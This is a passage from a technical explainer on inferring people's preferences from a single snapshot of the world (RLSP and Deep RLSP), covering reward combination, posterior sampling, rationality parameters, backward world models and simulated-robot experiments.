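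Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024), in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, tested a similar idea using full demonstrations from a simulated robot arm. They assumed that the reward for each task was known and tried to learn a "common-sense" reward that applied to every task, such as a reward for moving part of the arm at a certain speed. When they learned this reward from one kind of task, a new robot trained on that task reached between 82% and 93% of the target speed. On other tasks, it reached only 20% to 50%, because the learned reward had picked up details of the original task as well as the general rule.

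Training on varied tasks together produced a reward that carried over better. This supports Shah and Krasheninnikov's proposal, but it also suggests that the split would be hard to make from one snapshot of one person's work. Glazer and colleagues had thousands of demonstrations and already knew the task rewards.

The split would also undo the success with the apples, because harvesting was Alice's task. If the robot dropped it, the specified reward of zero would leave it with nothing to do. Shah and colleagues are unsure whether a robot should take up tasks it has inferred, since it might do them instead of what Alice asked for. That can't happen in the apple world because Alice makes no request there. If she had asked the robot to set the table, the additive method might still have sent it to pick apples first, depending on λ. An inferred dislike of broken vases could also interfere with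 a request, but it is less likely to make the robot do a different job.

#### Asking Alice

Shah and Krasheninnikov say that, ideally, the robot would notice when the two rewards conflict and ask Alice what to do. In the messy room, asking her one question would resolve the conflict, which neither adjusting λ nor simulating a longer past can do.

Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, developed methods that allow such questions. In their example, Alice says she wants avocado toast, but her past choices suggest she prefers cake. If one source confidently favours toast and the other confidently favours cake, at least one of them must be based on a bad assumption. Adding the rewards gives a single set of weights that hides this disagreement, so they wanted the robot to become less certain instead.

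Their main method simulates behaviour under both rewards, with the agent pursuing toast in some runs and cake in the rest. IRL then finds one reward that fits the whole mixture. Repeating this with different mixtures produces a range of plausible rewards. They prove that following any reward in this range earns, on average, at least as much true reward as following the worse of the two original rewards. This guarantee is modest because both original rewards could be bad.

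One experiment compared seven ways of combining rewards in a cooking gridworld, where flour can become pasta or dough, and dough can become cake or toast. None of these steps can be undone. In one test the robot found a cake in the kitchen, and RLSP inferred a weight of about 0.1 on cakes and almost zero on other food. The specified reward also favoured cake. Six of the seven methods led the robot to make another cake, so uncertainty didn't usually stop it from acting when the inferred and specified rewards agreed.

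For the conflict between toast and cake, Krasheninnikov and colleagues wrote both rewards by hand. The best plan was to make dough, which is useful for either, and then stop before the choice became irreversible. Their main method and a variant of it were the least likely to let the toast reward override the cake reward, though they sometimes led the robot to do nothing. The researchers didn't test the next step, in which the robot asks Alice which one she wants.

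A robot can also learn from corrections that people make without being asked. Li, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints*, built a table-tidying system in which a language model learns from instructions and from people's adjustments to the robot's work. The system doesn't reconstruct the past, but learning from an adjustment avoids some of the difficulties of learning from a snapshot. If Alice moves a cup that the robot has just put away, the robot knows where the cup was before and that she chose to move it.

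## Sampling many rewards, and treating the state as a choice

RLSP gives the robot one weight for each feature, with no measure of how uncertain that weight is. Researchers have proposed two other ways to interpret a snapshot. One keeps RLSP's likelihood but works out how probable each possible θ is, and the other replaces the likelihood.

### Drawing samples from the posterior

The *posterior* is the probability of each θ given the snapshot. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to the likelihood times the prior:

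$$p(\theta \mid s_0) \propto p(s_0 \mid \theta)\, p(\theta).$$

Shah and colleagues describe an algorithm that samples from it by *Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC). This is a random walk through the possible weights that visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. It works as follows:

1. Draw a first θ from the prior. Run soft value iteration, the backward computation of $Q$ and $V$, to get Alice's policy. Then compute the likelihood times the prior and call the product $p$.
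2. Propose new weights θ′ by adding Gaussian noise to θ.
3. Run soft value iteration again for θ′, starting from the old $V$, and compute the new product $p'$.
4. Move to θ′ with probability $\min(1, p'/p)$, and otherwise stay at θ.
5. Add the current weights to the list of samples and go back to step 2.

In the careful-or-careless example with $T=3$ and a standard normal prior, the likelihood of an intact vase is 0.125 at θ = 0 and 0.544 at θ = −1. The prior makes −1 about 0.61 times as likely as 0. Moving from 0 to −1 raises the product of likelihood and relative prior from 0.125 to 0.330, so the walk always accepts that move. It accepts the reverse move 38% of the time and otherwise adds −1 to the list again.

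After many steps, the samples average about −0.99, close to RLSP's estimate of −0.92. Their spread also shows how uncertain that estimate is. About 8% are positive, which would mean Alice likes broken vases, and about 9% are below −2.

Shah and colleagues reduced the samples to their mean, which discards this extra information. In initial experiments the algorithm was slower and noisier than following the gradient, so they did not test it further. It is slow because every proposal requires solving Alice's planning problem again. The samples in this example have a standard deviation of 0.73, so bringing the standard error of their mean down to 0.05 would take more than 200 independent samples, and more still in practice because successive samples aren't independent. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) describes the trade-off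 in choosing a step size. The walk rejects most large jumps, while small jumps produce nearly identical samples.

Their solution is to take the random walk through values of $Q$ instead of rewards. Computing $Q$ from a reward requires solving a planning problem, but computing the reward from $Q$ takes only one step of the Bellman equation. The gradient is also easy to compute this way, and it guides the walk to distant proposals that are still likely to be accepted.

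The shortcut works well for demonstrations, whose likelihood depends directly on $Q$, but it would probably help RLSP less. The robot would still have to sum over pasts after each proposal, and a room with 100 states, five actions and ten steps has 5,000 values of $Q$ but perhaps three reward weights.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) replaces exact sampling with a neural network that outputs an approximate Gaussian posterior over $Q$. The method learned to play the Atari games Pong and Space Invaders from raw pixels with 20 demonstrations, so computing a posterior no longer restricts IRL to tiny worlds. But it too learns from recorded states and actions, which a snapshot doesn't provide.

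### Cautious plans and useful questions

A full posterior would let the robot plan cautiously. With the far vase, the likelihood is nearly flat, so the posterior for the weight on broken vases stays close to the prior, centred on zero with a wide spread. The robot could judge each plan by its average reward in the worst tenth of cases, a criterion called *conditional value at risk*. The lowest tenth of a standard normal distribution averages −1.755. In the earlier 20-step example, walking over the vase therefore gains 2λ at the purple door and loses 18 × 1.755, or about 31.6, in those cases. The robot takes the detour if λ is below about 15.8, whereas with a point estimate of zero it walked over the vase at every λ.

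However, if the designer had counted *unbroken* vases, the uncertain weight would apply to keeping the vase, and the same cautious robot would break it to avoid the risk. Comparing each plan with leaving the room alone fixes this. Like the penalty methods, this comparison also makes the robot wary of every change it has no evidence about. Unlike with those methods, the robot would become less wary where the snapshot did contain evidence, as with Alice's used battery.

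Bajgar and colleagues tested cautious planning with demonstrations in 100 random gridworlds, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the best policy for the true reward scores 100. Caution gained little over planning for the posterior's average reward. With accurate posterior samples, it raised the average score in the worst tenth of cases from 59.9 to 62.1. With their faster approximation, it raised that score only from 49.0 to 49.7, and the average over all cases fell from 106.4 to 89.6. Both methods did far better in the worst cases than the policy that was optimal for the true reward, which scored −4.1 because it was not designed to avoid states that the demonstrations left uncertain.

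A posterior can also help the robot decide what to ask. In the single-choice version of the battery example, where RLSP inferred a spurious dislike of batteries, the posterior still gives about a 35% chance that Alice likes having them. A robot with this posterior could ask her before throwing away the spares.

In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) study which demonstrations a robot should ask for. The robot chooses a starting point and asks a person to demonstrate from there. In one gridworld, the rewards of mud, water and lava are unknown to the robot, and it picks the starting point from which a demonstration should reduce its uncertainty most on average.

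An earlier method instead asked for demonstrations where the person's actions were hardest to predict. Bajgar and colleagues show that this method can keep asking about the same place forever and learn nothing, because if two routes are equally good, the person's choice stays unpredictable however often the robot watches. They also distinguish learning a reward from learning what to do. If the detour is best for every plausible weight on broken vases, the robot doesn't need to ask Alice exactly how much she minds them.

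### The state as one option among many

Jeon and colleagues replace the likelihood. They treat the observed state as an option that the person chose from the set of all possible states, and score each option by the average reward of the trajectories that end there:

$$P(s_0 \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, \bar r(s_0)\big)}{\sum_{s} \exp\big(\beta\, \bar r(s)\big)}.$$

Here $\bar r(s)$ is the average total reward over all $T$-step pasts ending in $s$, with every past weighted equally, and β is the rationality parameter. In the paper's example, people can reach a goal by a paved path or across a carpet. If the carpet is pristine, people must have chosen to keep off it, so the robot should keep off it too.

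In the vase example, the only past that leads to an intact vase has a total reward of 0, and the seven that lead to a broken vase average 17/7 broken steps. With β = 1, the probability of an intact vase is therefore

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{17\theta/7}}.$$

The results differ considerably from those of the original likelihood:

| | Original likelihood | State as a choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of an intact vase at θ = 0 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
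| Probability of an intact vase at θ = −1 | 0.544 | 0.919 |
| Ratio of the two, $T=3$ | 4.4 | 1.8 |
| Ratio of the two, $T=10$ | 440 | 2.0 |
| Gradient at θ = 0 from an intact vase, $T=3$ | −2.1 | −1.2 |
| Gradient at θ = 0 from a broken vase, $T=3$ | +0.3 | +1.2 |

Most of the difference comes from ignoring how many pasts lead to each state. The original likelihood sums the exponentials of the seven rewards. Averaging the exponentials instead would raise the probability at θ = −1 from 0.544 to 0.893, and averaging the rewards before taking the exponential would raise it further to 0.919. Jeon and colleagues note that the two models would agree only if a linear distribution replaced the Boltzmann distribution.

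Ignoring the number of pasts that lead to each state discards much of the evidence. An indifferent Alice is equally likely to choose either state, so an intact vase is at most twice as probable under any other θ as under indifference, however long it has survived. A broken vase also becomes as strong a sign that she wanted it broken as an intact vase is that she wanted it whole, even though she could have broken it with one careless step.

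In the room with the far vase, the choice model would also infer that Alice dislikes broken vases. It treats "Alice at her door, vase broken" as an option she turned down, without accounting for how far out of her way she would have had to go to break the vase. The robot would probably spare the vase, but without good evidence that Alice cared about it.

In return, the choice model is less sensitive to duplicate actions. If a broken vase left Alice with one action instead of two, the original ratio at $T=3$ would fall from 4.4 to 2.6, while the choice model's would fall only from 1.84 to 1.76. But the choice model is sensitive to duplicate states. If the modeller distinguished seven patterns of broken pieces, an indifferent Alice would again leave the vase intact only one time in eight.

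The choice model is attractive mainly because it puts snapshots in the same form as demonstrations, corrections, instructions and switching a robot off. If these kinds of evidence are independent given the reward, a robot can multiply their likelihoods, with a separate β for each kind.

### How reliable is Alice?

At β = 0, Alice chooses at random. As β grows she approaches perfect rationality, and a negative β would mean she tends to choose badly. Jeon and colleagues derive the model from Herbert Simon's idea that people *satisfice*, or settle for an option that is good enough. If we know only how far, on average, someone's choices fall short of the best reward, maximising entropy again gives the Boltzmann distribution, and the shortfall determines β. In the vase example with θ = −1, Alice's average shortfall is 1.21 at β = 0 and 0.20 at β = 1.

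Here is how β affects what a robot with a standard normal prior would conclude under the choice model:

| β | Chance that Alice likes broken vases, if the vase is intact | The same, if the vase is broken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 45% | 55% |
| 1 | 19% | 81% |
| 10 | 2% | 98% |

If Alice broke the vase by accident, a robot that assumes β = 10 will be almost certain that she wanted it broken. A robot that assumes β = 0.1 will learn very little, which is a much less harmful mistake.

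Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, also found that overestimating β did more damage than underestimating it, using demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops. They prove that if a person chooses perfectly, the true reward is among the best-fitting ones at any nonnegative β. But if the person makes a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises.

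They recommend measuring β by asking people to pursue a known reward and seeing how well they do. In a study with seven people, this improved what the robot learned from demonstrations, which the researchers had made difficult by adding slippery controls. It made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. In simulations, a fitted β partly compensated for short-sightedness, but not for excessive optimism.

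Measuring β for a snapshot would be much harder, because an experimenter would have to choose preferences for Alice and ask her to live in a room for a while as if they were her own. Without such a measurement, Ghosal and colleagues' advice to err toward a low β seems sensible for snapshots too.

β also affects what a robot should ask for. In Jeon and colleagues' gridworlds, the best strategy was to request demonstrations early on and comparisons later. Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons are more informative from the start if the person is unreliable, because a demonstration leaves room for many uninformative choices and a well-chosen comparison doesn't. A snapshot is like a demonstration in this respect, since the person could have left the room in a great many states.

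More recent work on combining kinds of feedback has not used the single observed state. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) compare ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and preferences between descriptions. They deliberately limit themselves to explicit feedback, which excludes the state of the world, and simulate all of it. Averaging the reward models from all six types matched the best single type for one simulated robot but did no better than the average type for another. Adding more kinds of evidence therefore doesn't guarantee a better reward, even when all of it is explicit.

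### Changing the scene on purpose

The hidden past matters much less if the robot knows how the scene looked before someone deliberately changed it. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026), a robot arm repeats a fixed motion while a person rearranges the objects around it until the motion is acceptable.

People usually correct a robot arm by pushing it. If the arm passes over a laptop and someone pushes the arm aside, the push also moves it away from the table's edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture. Any of these could be the reason for the correction. If the person moves the laptop instead, the arm's motion stays the same, so it can't be the reason for the change. Changing the scene can also express preferences that pushing the arm can't, such as keeping a cup away from the laptop.

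Their system, FERRET, learns a new feature from sequences that start with an objectionable arrangement and end with an acceptable one. In one test, a cup stood beside the laptop, and the arm had to avoid only the laptop. When Ngui and colleagues corrected the arm's path, all of their models instead treated the area around both objects' original positions as bad.

When the researchers moved the laptop instead, a model given each object's type and its position relative to the robot's hand learned roughly the right feature. Two models that had to work out such relations themselves marked too large an area as bad, and an older method failed to connect the feature with the laptop at all. So an edit can supply the missing evidence, but the robot still needs a suitable way to represent it.

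In the vase example, if the robot had seen the vase intact one step before finding it broken, only one of the seven possible pasts would remain. The earlier scene would also show whether a missing battery was already gone when Alice arrived. Since the person makes the edit in response to the robot's motion, the robot doesn't need to consider whether the change was an accident, a side effect or preparation for moving house.

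The reason for an edit can still be unclear, because moving a laptop away from the arm may also move it away from the cup or closer to the table's edge. Ngui and colleagues generated all the edits themselves and have not yet tested the method with users. They also leave for future work how much each learned feature should count, and suggest that people could show this by stopping an edit as soon as the motion becomes acceptable. An edit also takes someone's time and gives evidence only about a motion they have watched, whereas a snapshot is available as soon as the robot arrives.

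## Simulating backwards with learned models

RLSP's exact recursions have to visit every state, so they can't be used for a walking robot, whose state consists of continuous quantities such as the angle and speed of each joint. Rounding these quantities still leaves too many states. If 17 numbers describe the robot and each is rounded to one of ten values, there are 10¹⁷ states.

Simulating forwards and keeping only the runs that end in the observed state would also fail. An indifferent Alice leaves the vase intact in one out of eight three-step runs, but a simulated robot has essentially no chance of ending a run with exactly the observed angles and speeds. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski's approximation accepts endings that are close, but these become rarer with each additional number that has to match.

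Lindner and colleagues instead simulate backwards from the snapshot, so every run fits it by construction. This requires models that run in reverse, which their algorithm, Deep RLSP, learns from data.

### Sampling a past one step at a time

The exact gradient weights each past by its probability given the snapshot and the current guess about Alice. Lindner and colleagues split that probability into two factors for each time step:

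$$p(\text{past} \mid s_0, \theta) = \prod_{t=-T}^{-1} \pi_t^{-1}(a_t \mid s_{t+1}, \theta)\; P_t^{-1}(s_t \mid a_t, s_{t+1}, \theta).$$

The first factor is the *inverse policy*, the probability that Alice took action $a_t$ given the state that followed. The second is the *inverse environment dynamics*, the probability of each previous state given that action and the state it led to. (Roboticists more often use "inverse dynamics" for a model that infers the action taken between two successive states.) The split relies on the Markov assumption that, given the state at one moment, later events carry no further information about earlier ones.

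To sample a past, the algorithm starts at $s_0$, draws an action from the inverse policy, draws the state before that action from the inverse dynamics, and repeats this $T$ times.

Suppose the robot finds a broken vase after three steps and currently assumes θ = 0. Four of the seven possible pasts end with a careless step, so the inverse policy gives a careless last step a probability of 57%. If the last step was careless, the vase had a 25% chance of being intact just before it. If the last step was careful, the vase was already broken.

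These figures depend on θ. At θ = −1, the chance of a careless last step rises to 72%, and the chance that such a step broke an intact vase rises from 25% to 61%. Deep RLSP retrains its inverse policy as θ changes, but it trains its inverse dynamics only once, mostly on random behaviour. In this example, the second figure would therefore stay at 25% whatever the robot came to believe about Alice. Training the inverse dynamics only once does little harm when only one previous state could have led to the current one through a given action, which is nearly true of the simulated robots used to test Deep RLSP.

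### Backward runs minus forward runs

For each sampled past, the algorithm needs the IRL gradient for a complete trajectory. Lindner and colleagues drop the correction for luck and estimate the expected feature total by simulating forwards:

$$\nabla_\theta \ln p(s_0 \mid \theta) \approx \mathbb{E}_{\text{backward}}\left[\, \sum_{t=-T}^{0} f(s_t) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{forward from } s_{-T}}\left[\, \sum_{t=-T}^{0} f(s'_t) \right] \right].$$

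The forward runs start from the states that the backward runs reached. The gradient raises the weights of features that are more common in what Alice must have done than in what she would do if θ were right, and lowers the weights of features that are less common.

The backward and forward runs can differ because the robot's one snapshot constrains only the backward runs. They would agree on average if the model itself had generated the snapshot, since the inverse models undo the forward ones. At θ = 0, for example, an intact vase lowers θ seven times as much as a broken one raises it, but is only a seventh as likely, so the two effects cancel on average.

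If the vase is intact, it stays intact throughout every backward run. The forward runs start with an intact vase too, but the policy for the current θ may break it:

| Current θ | Broken steps in backward runs | Broken steps in forward runs | Gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +1 | 0 | 2.77 | −2.77 |
| 0 | 0 | 2.13 | −2.13 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.82 | −0.82 |
| −3 | 0 | 0.06 | −0.06 |

When the robot's estimate of θ implies that Alice likes broken vases, the forward runs break the vase almost at once, and the gradient lowers the estimate sharply. The gradient shrinks as the forward runs come to resemble the backward ones.

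Lindner and colleagues drop the correction partly to save computation, since it would require extra forward runs from nearly every step of every backward run. Leaving it out can distort the gradient, as with the sturdy vase, but this matters less for the simulated robots. They move in MuJoCo, a physics simulator whose dynamics Lindner and colleagues describe as "almost deterministic", so there is little randomness to correct for.

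### The algorithm, step by step

Deep RLSP prepares its features and inverse dynamics first, then improves θ in a loop:

1. Let the robot act at random in the simulator and record what happens.
2. Train an autoencoder on the recorded states and use its internal representation as the features $f$.
3. Train the inverse dynamics on the recorded transitions. Choose θ at random and set $T=1$.
4. Train a policy for the current θ.
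5. Train an inverse policy to guess which action led to a given state.
6. Simulate 200 runs backwards from $s_0$ and 200 forwards from the states they reach. Subtract the average features and adjust θ.
7. Correct the simulated transitions with the real simulator and add them to a store of experience.
8. Increase $T$ by 1 if the gradient has become small enough, or after ten updates at the current horizon. Return to step 4 and continue until $T$ reaches 10.

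The first step does not require data from people. Random behaviour was not enough for one task, balancing a pendulum, because the pendulum fell so quickly that the inverse dynamics model never learned about balanced states, so Lindner and colleagues added recordings of an expert policy.

The autoencoder in the second step is a *variational autoencoder*, a pair of neural networks. An encoder turns a state into numbers, and a decoder is trained to reconstruct the state from them. The encoder produces 30 numbers, more than the state contains. Variational autoencoders usually include a penalty that keeps the representation simple, but Lindner and colleagues cut it to a thousandth of its normal strength because that improved the reconstructions.

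The reward is still linear in these features, and the algorithm fixes them before it estimates θ. Adjusting the features with the same gradient as θ could lead to a degenerate reward for reproducing the snapshot exactly. But reconstruction is an odd standard for choosing features, because it favours properties that vary a lot, whether or not anyone cares about them.

In the gridworlds, the purple door is one location among many, and nothing about its appearance would lead an autoencoder to represent it separately. Lindner and colleagues therefore gave Deep RLSP the original hand-written features in those worlds. Deep RLSP's success with the vase, train and apples doesn't show that a robot could have learned which features matter in Alice's room.

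The policy in step 4 comes from *soft actor-critic*, a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a neural network to maximise reward plus entropy. The Boltzmann policy maximises the same objective, so the network approximates a Boltzmann-rational person without listing states. Each update normally continues from the previous policy and takes 10,000 simulated steps for the cheetah, a two-legged running robot. With at most ten updates at each of ten horizons, policy training in the loop takes up to a million steps.

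To train the inverse policy, the algorithm takes states from its store of experience, uses the current policy to choose an action in each, and runs the simulator to find the next state. The inverse policy learns to predict the action from the next state. Several actions may plausibly have led to the same state, so it outputs a mixture of five bell curves instead of a single guess.

The simulated runs go into the store too, but a backward run may contain a transition that could never happen. Before storing a transition from state $s$ through action $a$, the algorithm puts the simulator in state $s$, performs $a$, and records the actual next state. This keeps impossible transitions out of the training data, but it doesn't correct the gradient, which the algorithm has already computed from the uncorrected backward runs.

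Lindner and colleagues found it crucial to start with a short horizon. Long backward and forward runs vary more, which makes them harder to match, and errors in the learned models have more time to build up. If a robot receives several independent snapshots, the algorithm averages their gradients.

### What is learned and what is given

The name Deep RLSP might suggest that every part is a neural network. One important part is not:

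| Part | Where it comes from | What it works on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Features | Autoencoder, trained once | Turns a raw observation into 30 numbers |
| Inverse environment dynamics | Neural network, trained once | Raw observations |
| Policy | Soft actor-critic, retrained as θ changes | Acts in the simulator |
| Inverse policy | Neural network, retrained as the policy changes | Guesses the last action from the learned features of a state |
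| Forward dynamics | The true simulator | Real simulated states |

The backward simulation uses raw observations rather than the autoencoder's representation. The inverse dynamics network takes the current observation and the last action, and predicts how the previous observation differed from the current one. This worked better than predicting the previous observation directly. Lindner and colleagues also added a little noise during training and clipped the predictions to the range of values in the data.

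This network predicts a single previous state for each state and action. A version that could represent several possible previous states didn't improve performance, which makes sense for simulated robots, where the previous state is nearly certain. But given a broken vase, a network that predicts only one state might output an unrealistic mix of an intact vase and a broken one.

The researchers also tried to replace the simulator with a learned model. One attempt used a *recurrent state-space model*, which summarises past observations in a latent state and learns how that state changes. Such a model would suit a robot that can't see some objects, such as a vase inside a cupboard. But the models were too brittle, so Deep RLSP found rewards and policies that worked in the learned model but not in the real environment. A simpler attempt, which learned forward dynamics from the initial recordings,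 failed in a similar way.

A common explanation for this kind of failure is that optimisation selects for a model's mistakes. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes how a planner can assign a high value to behaviour that would fail in reality, because the model wrongly predicts success. In Deep RLSP, such a mistake can also affect θ. If the model wrongly predicts that a cheetah can glide forwards without moving its legs, the forward runs will contain gliding, and the algorithm will adjust the reward in response to this impossible movement.

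The training data probably contributed to the problem, because a robot moving at random rarely runs, and Deep RLSP has to explain snapshots of robots that run well. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) notes that when models infer unrecorded actions, their errors are concentrated at the edges of the training data. A backward simulation that starts from a skilled robot's state may be near that edge from its first step. Lindner and colleagues tried collecting more data and updating the inverse dynamics and features during the main loop, but performance didn't improve and sometimes fell considerably, apparently because the features changed too much and the other networks lost what they had learned.

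This leaves a large gap between the experiments and Alice's home, for which nobody has a perfect simulator. Shah and colleagues had suggested in 2019 that a robot could learn a dynamics model while acting in its environment and revise its estimate of people's preferences as the model improved. The robot would also need data about what people do there. Lindner and colleagues note that the "human" and the "robot" were the same in the MuJoCo experiments, so recordings of the robot's own movements were enough. A robot arm that only pushed things around Alice's kitchen would not learn how the kitchen changes when she cooks.

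### Forgetting where the past began

The gradient formula doesn't include the distribution over start states, but in principle the inverse models should contain that information. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a robot that sees Alice leaving San Francisco airport. The inverse policy should predict flights from New York if she started there, and flights from Tokyo if she started in Tokyo.

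Getting this right would require training both inverse models only on runs of exactly $T$ steps that begin in plausible start states. Deep RLSP trains them on more varied data instead, so it has no information about where Alice began.

Simulating backwards from the observed state lets the models learn from the kinds of states they will meet in use, and the algorithm works even when the environment's initial state is unknown. The horizon also no longer has to match the time Alice spent acting, so Deep RLSP can begin with $T=1$ and increase it gradually. But a robot that looks back only ten steps can't use the extra evidence from a vase that has stayed intact for much longer.

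Lindner and colleagues also point out that Deep RLSP could settle on a solution in which nothing ever happened. If the current θ leads to a policy that leaves apples alone, an inverse policy trained on that behaviour will generate pasts in which the two apples were in the basket all along. The forward runs then start with two apples in the basket and leave them there. The backward and forward runs match, so the gradient is zero and the robot never learns that anyone wanted apples. Exact RLSP avoids this if it is given an initial state with an empty basket, since Alice must then have filled it.

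This problem did not arise in the experiments. One reason may be that the snapshots of MuJoCo robots include the speed of each joint. A cheetah in mid-stride can't have been standing still a moment earlier, whereas a basket of apples looks the same whether someone filled it today or last week.

As a precaution, they devised a way to restore some of the missing information. When a distribution over start states is available, they draw a state from it and weight each backward run by the *cosine similarity* between that state and the one the run reached. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and equals 1 when the directions are identical. The weighting changed nothing in the gridworlds and made little difference overall for the simulated robots.

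Weighting the backward runs is a loose substitute for knowing the start state. Suppose Alice began with no apples in the basket and three on the trees, written (0, 3). A backward run that reaches (0, 3) gets a weight of 1. A run that reaches (2, 1), with two apples already in the basket at the start, should get a weight of zero but gets 0.45. If every sampled run reaches (2, 1), no choice of weights can add the missing past in which Alice picked the apples.

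### Errors that grow with every step back

Deep RLSP stops at a horizon of 10 steps because longer horizons made it perform worse. Lindner and colleagues tried horizons of up to 30 and suspected that errors in the inverse dynamics were building up. The simulated pasts supported this, since they looked reasonable for up to 10 steps but had much larger errors between 10 and 30.

Each backward step takes the previous prediction as its input, so a small mistake affects everything before it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a rough formula for the same problem in forward prediction. If a model makes an error of at most ε at each step and the dynamics multiply existing errors by $L$, the total after $H$ steps is at most

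$$\varepsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{H-1}) = \varepsilon\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1}.$$

Running a learned model backwards can make its errors worse. Friction tends to bring different motions to the same resting state, so it shrinks errors in forward predictions. In *SmallWorlds* (2025), which tests learned models of simple environments, prediction errors for a spinning object fell over time, probably because the object came to rest. In reverse, friction magnifies errors, because it is hard to tell from a resting object how fast it used to spin.

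Suppose each forward step shrinks differences by 10%, so that $L$ is 0.9 forwards and 1/0.9 backwards. After 10 steps, the bound is 6.5ε forwards and 17ε backwards. After 30 steps, it is 9.6ε forwards and 203ε backwards. So an inverse model can be as accurate as a forward model over one step but far less accurate over thirty.

Newer research suggests some possible remedies, though none of it tests Deep RLSP. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) trains a model to predict the state many steps ahead directly, without feeding predictions back into itself. This avoids magnifying errors at each step, but the prediction becomes harder to learn as the distance grows. A backward version would also have to fill in the states in between, because the gradient sums features over the whole past.

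*Time Reversal Symmetry for Efficient Robotic Manipulations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead filters out steps that seem physically impossible. It creates extra training data by reversing recorded movements, such as making a door close instead of open. A forward model then predicts the result of each reversed step, and the method discards the step if the prediction misses the intended state by more than a set threshold. Deep RLSP could use the true simulator to apply the same test to its backward runs before computing the gradient.

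### Backward models since Deep RLSP

Lindner and colleagues thought their simple networks were unlikely to work in much larger environments or on real robots, but hoped their method could make use of better learned models. *World models*, which predict how an environment changes in response to actions, have since improved a great deal, and some from 2025 and 2026 can run backwards. No published work uses these to infer rewards, and Deep RLSP appears to be the only method that infers rewards with learned backward models.

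The model most similar in construction to Deep RLSP's is the "reverse world model" that Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) present in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*. Like Deep RLSP's inverse dynamics model, it predicts the previous state from the current state and the action between them. They trained it by running DreamerV3, an established system for learning world models, on recorded experience in reverse order.

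Their purpose was to explain why an agent failed. When a household agent does something other than what a person expected, the reverse model generates a picture of how the world would have had to look for the agent to take the expected action. In a study, 70 people watched an agent fail to make coffee in a game-like world where someone had moved, blocked or removed an object. Those who also saw the generated pictures understood the agent's behaviour significantly better. Here the person supplies the action, whereas Deep RLSP has to infer it.

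*LeHami* (Yalovetzky, Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) presents a world model that is reversible by design because it is based on Hamiltonian mechanics, a formulation of physics in which distinct states never merge. Reversing the time step and replaying the recorded actions in reverse order takes the model back to earlier states. In tests on systems such as pendulums and masses on springs, it recovered earlier video frames as well as it predicted later ones.

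This is encouraging for long backward simulations of simple mechanical systems, but two obstacles would remain in Alice's room. Nobody recorded her actions, so the robot would still need an inverse policy. Different pasts also merge into the same broken vase, at least in any description that ignores where each fragment lies. A model that doesn't allow merging would have to keep track of details that the robot can't see. *AI in a vat* (2025), a theoretical paper about testing and interpreting AI systems in simulated worlds, proves substantial limits on which world models can run in reverse. It also shows how to keep a probability distribution over past states, given a later sequence of actions and outcomes. That would suit the vase better, although a single snapshot provides much less evidence than a sequence.

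Other projects use backward prediction only to improve forward models. *Σ-LeWM* (2026) trains a robot's world model to predict both the next state and the previous one, then plans with the forward part alone. *Toward Stable World Models* (2025) trains video-based models to undo actions, so that a simulated place is more likely to look the same when the viewer returns to it. *Rollback* (2026) rewinds a world model to earlier decisions and tries alternatives to improve a robot's policy. It scores the alternatives by their outcomes and doesn't infer what anyone wanted.

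The work whose input is most like RLSP's is *Generating the Past, Present and Future from a Motion-Blurred Image* (2025), which uses a large video model to generate what happened just before, during and after a single blurred photograph. In one test, it reconstructed three frames from before the exposure at 240 frames per second, which together cover about an eightieth of a second. Much of the knowledge of motion this requires seems to come from the model's training on large numbers of ordinary videos. The blur also helps, because it records which way things were moving, much as joint speeds do in a snapshot of a MuJoCo robot. A sharp photograph of Alice's living room has no such record of the months she has spent there.

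## The pendulum, cheetah and hopper experiments

In 2021, Lindner and colleagues tested Deep RLSP on the gridworlds from 2019 and then on three simulated robots: a cart that balances a pole (the inverted pendulum), a two-legged cheetah and a one-legged hopper.

The gridworld experiments kept the hand-made features and raised λ until the robot's behaviour changed. Deep RLSP passed the tests that the exact algorithm had passed. AverageFeatures, which rewards resemblance to the observed state and ignores the past, failed the tests with the near vase, the toy train and the batteries.

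The battery failure, like the one with the near vase, depends on how the designer counts things. In the 15-step battery example, delivering the battery gives 7 more steps with the train running but leaves one battery fewer for 12 steps. The snapshot contains one battery and one running train, so AverageFeatures weights them equally and favours keeping the battery by 12 to 7. If the designer had counted *used* batteries, the snapshot would also have contained one, and the same method would have rewarded using another.

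Deep RLSP infers the same preference under either count, as RLSP does with vases. The simulated past gives the robot something to compare the snapshot with, which is an advantage over AverageFeatures.

### States sampled from a trained policy

To produce the observed states without a person, Lindner and colleagues trained a policy on each task's true reward, ran it, and sampled 1, 10 or 50 states from those runs. Deep RLSP received only these states. They then trained a new policy on the inferred reward, for much longer than in Deep RLSP's own loop, and scored it on the true reward. They ran every test with three random seeds.

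The pendulum earns one point for each time step the pole stays up, to a maximum of 1,000. The cheetah's score is roughly its speed added up over 1,000 steps, so a score of 13,000 means an average of about 13 metres per second. A separate test rewards it for running backwards. At each step, the hopper earns its forward speed plus one point for staying upright.

Besides AverageFeatures, there were two other methods for comparison:

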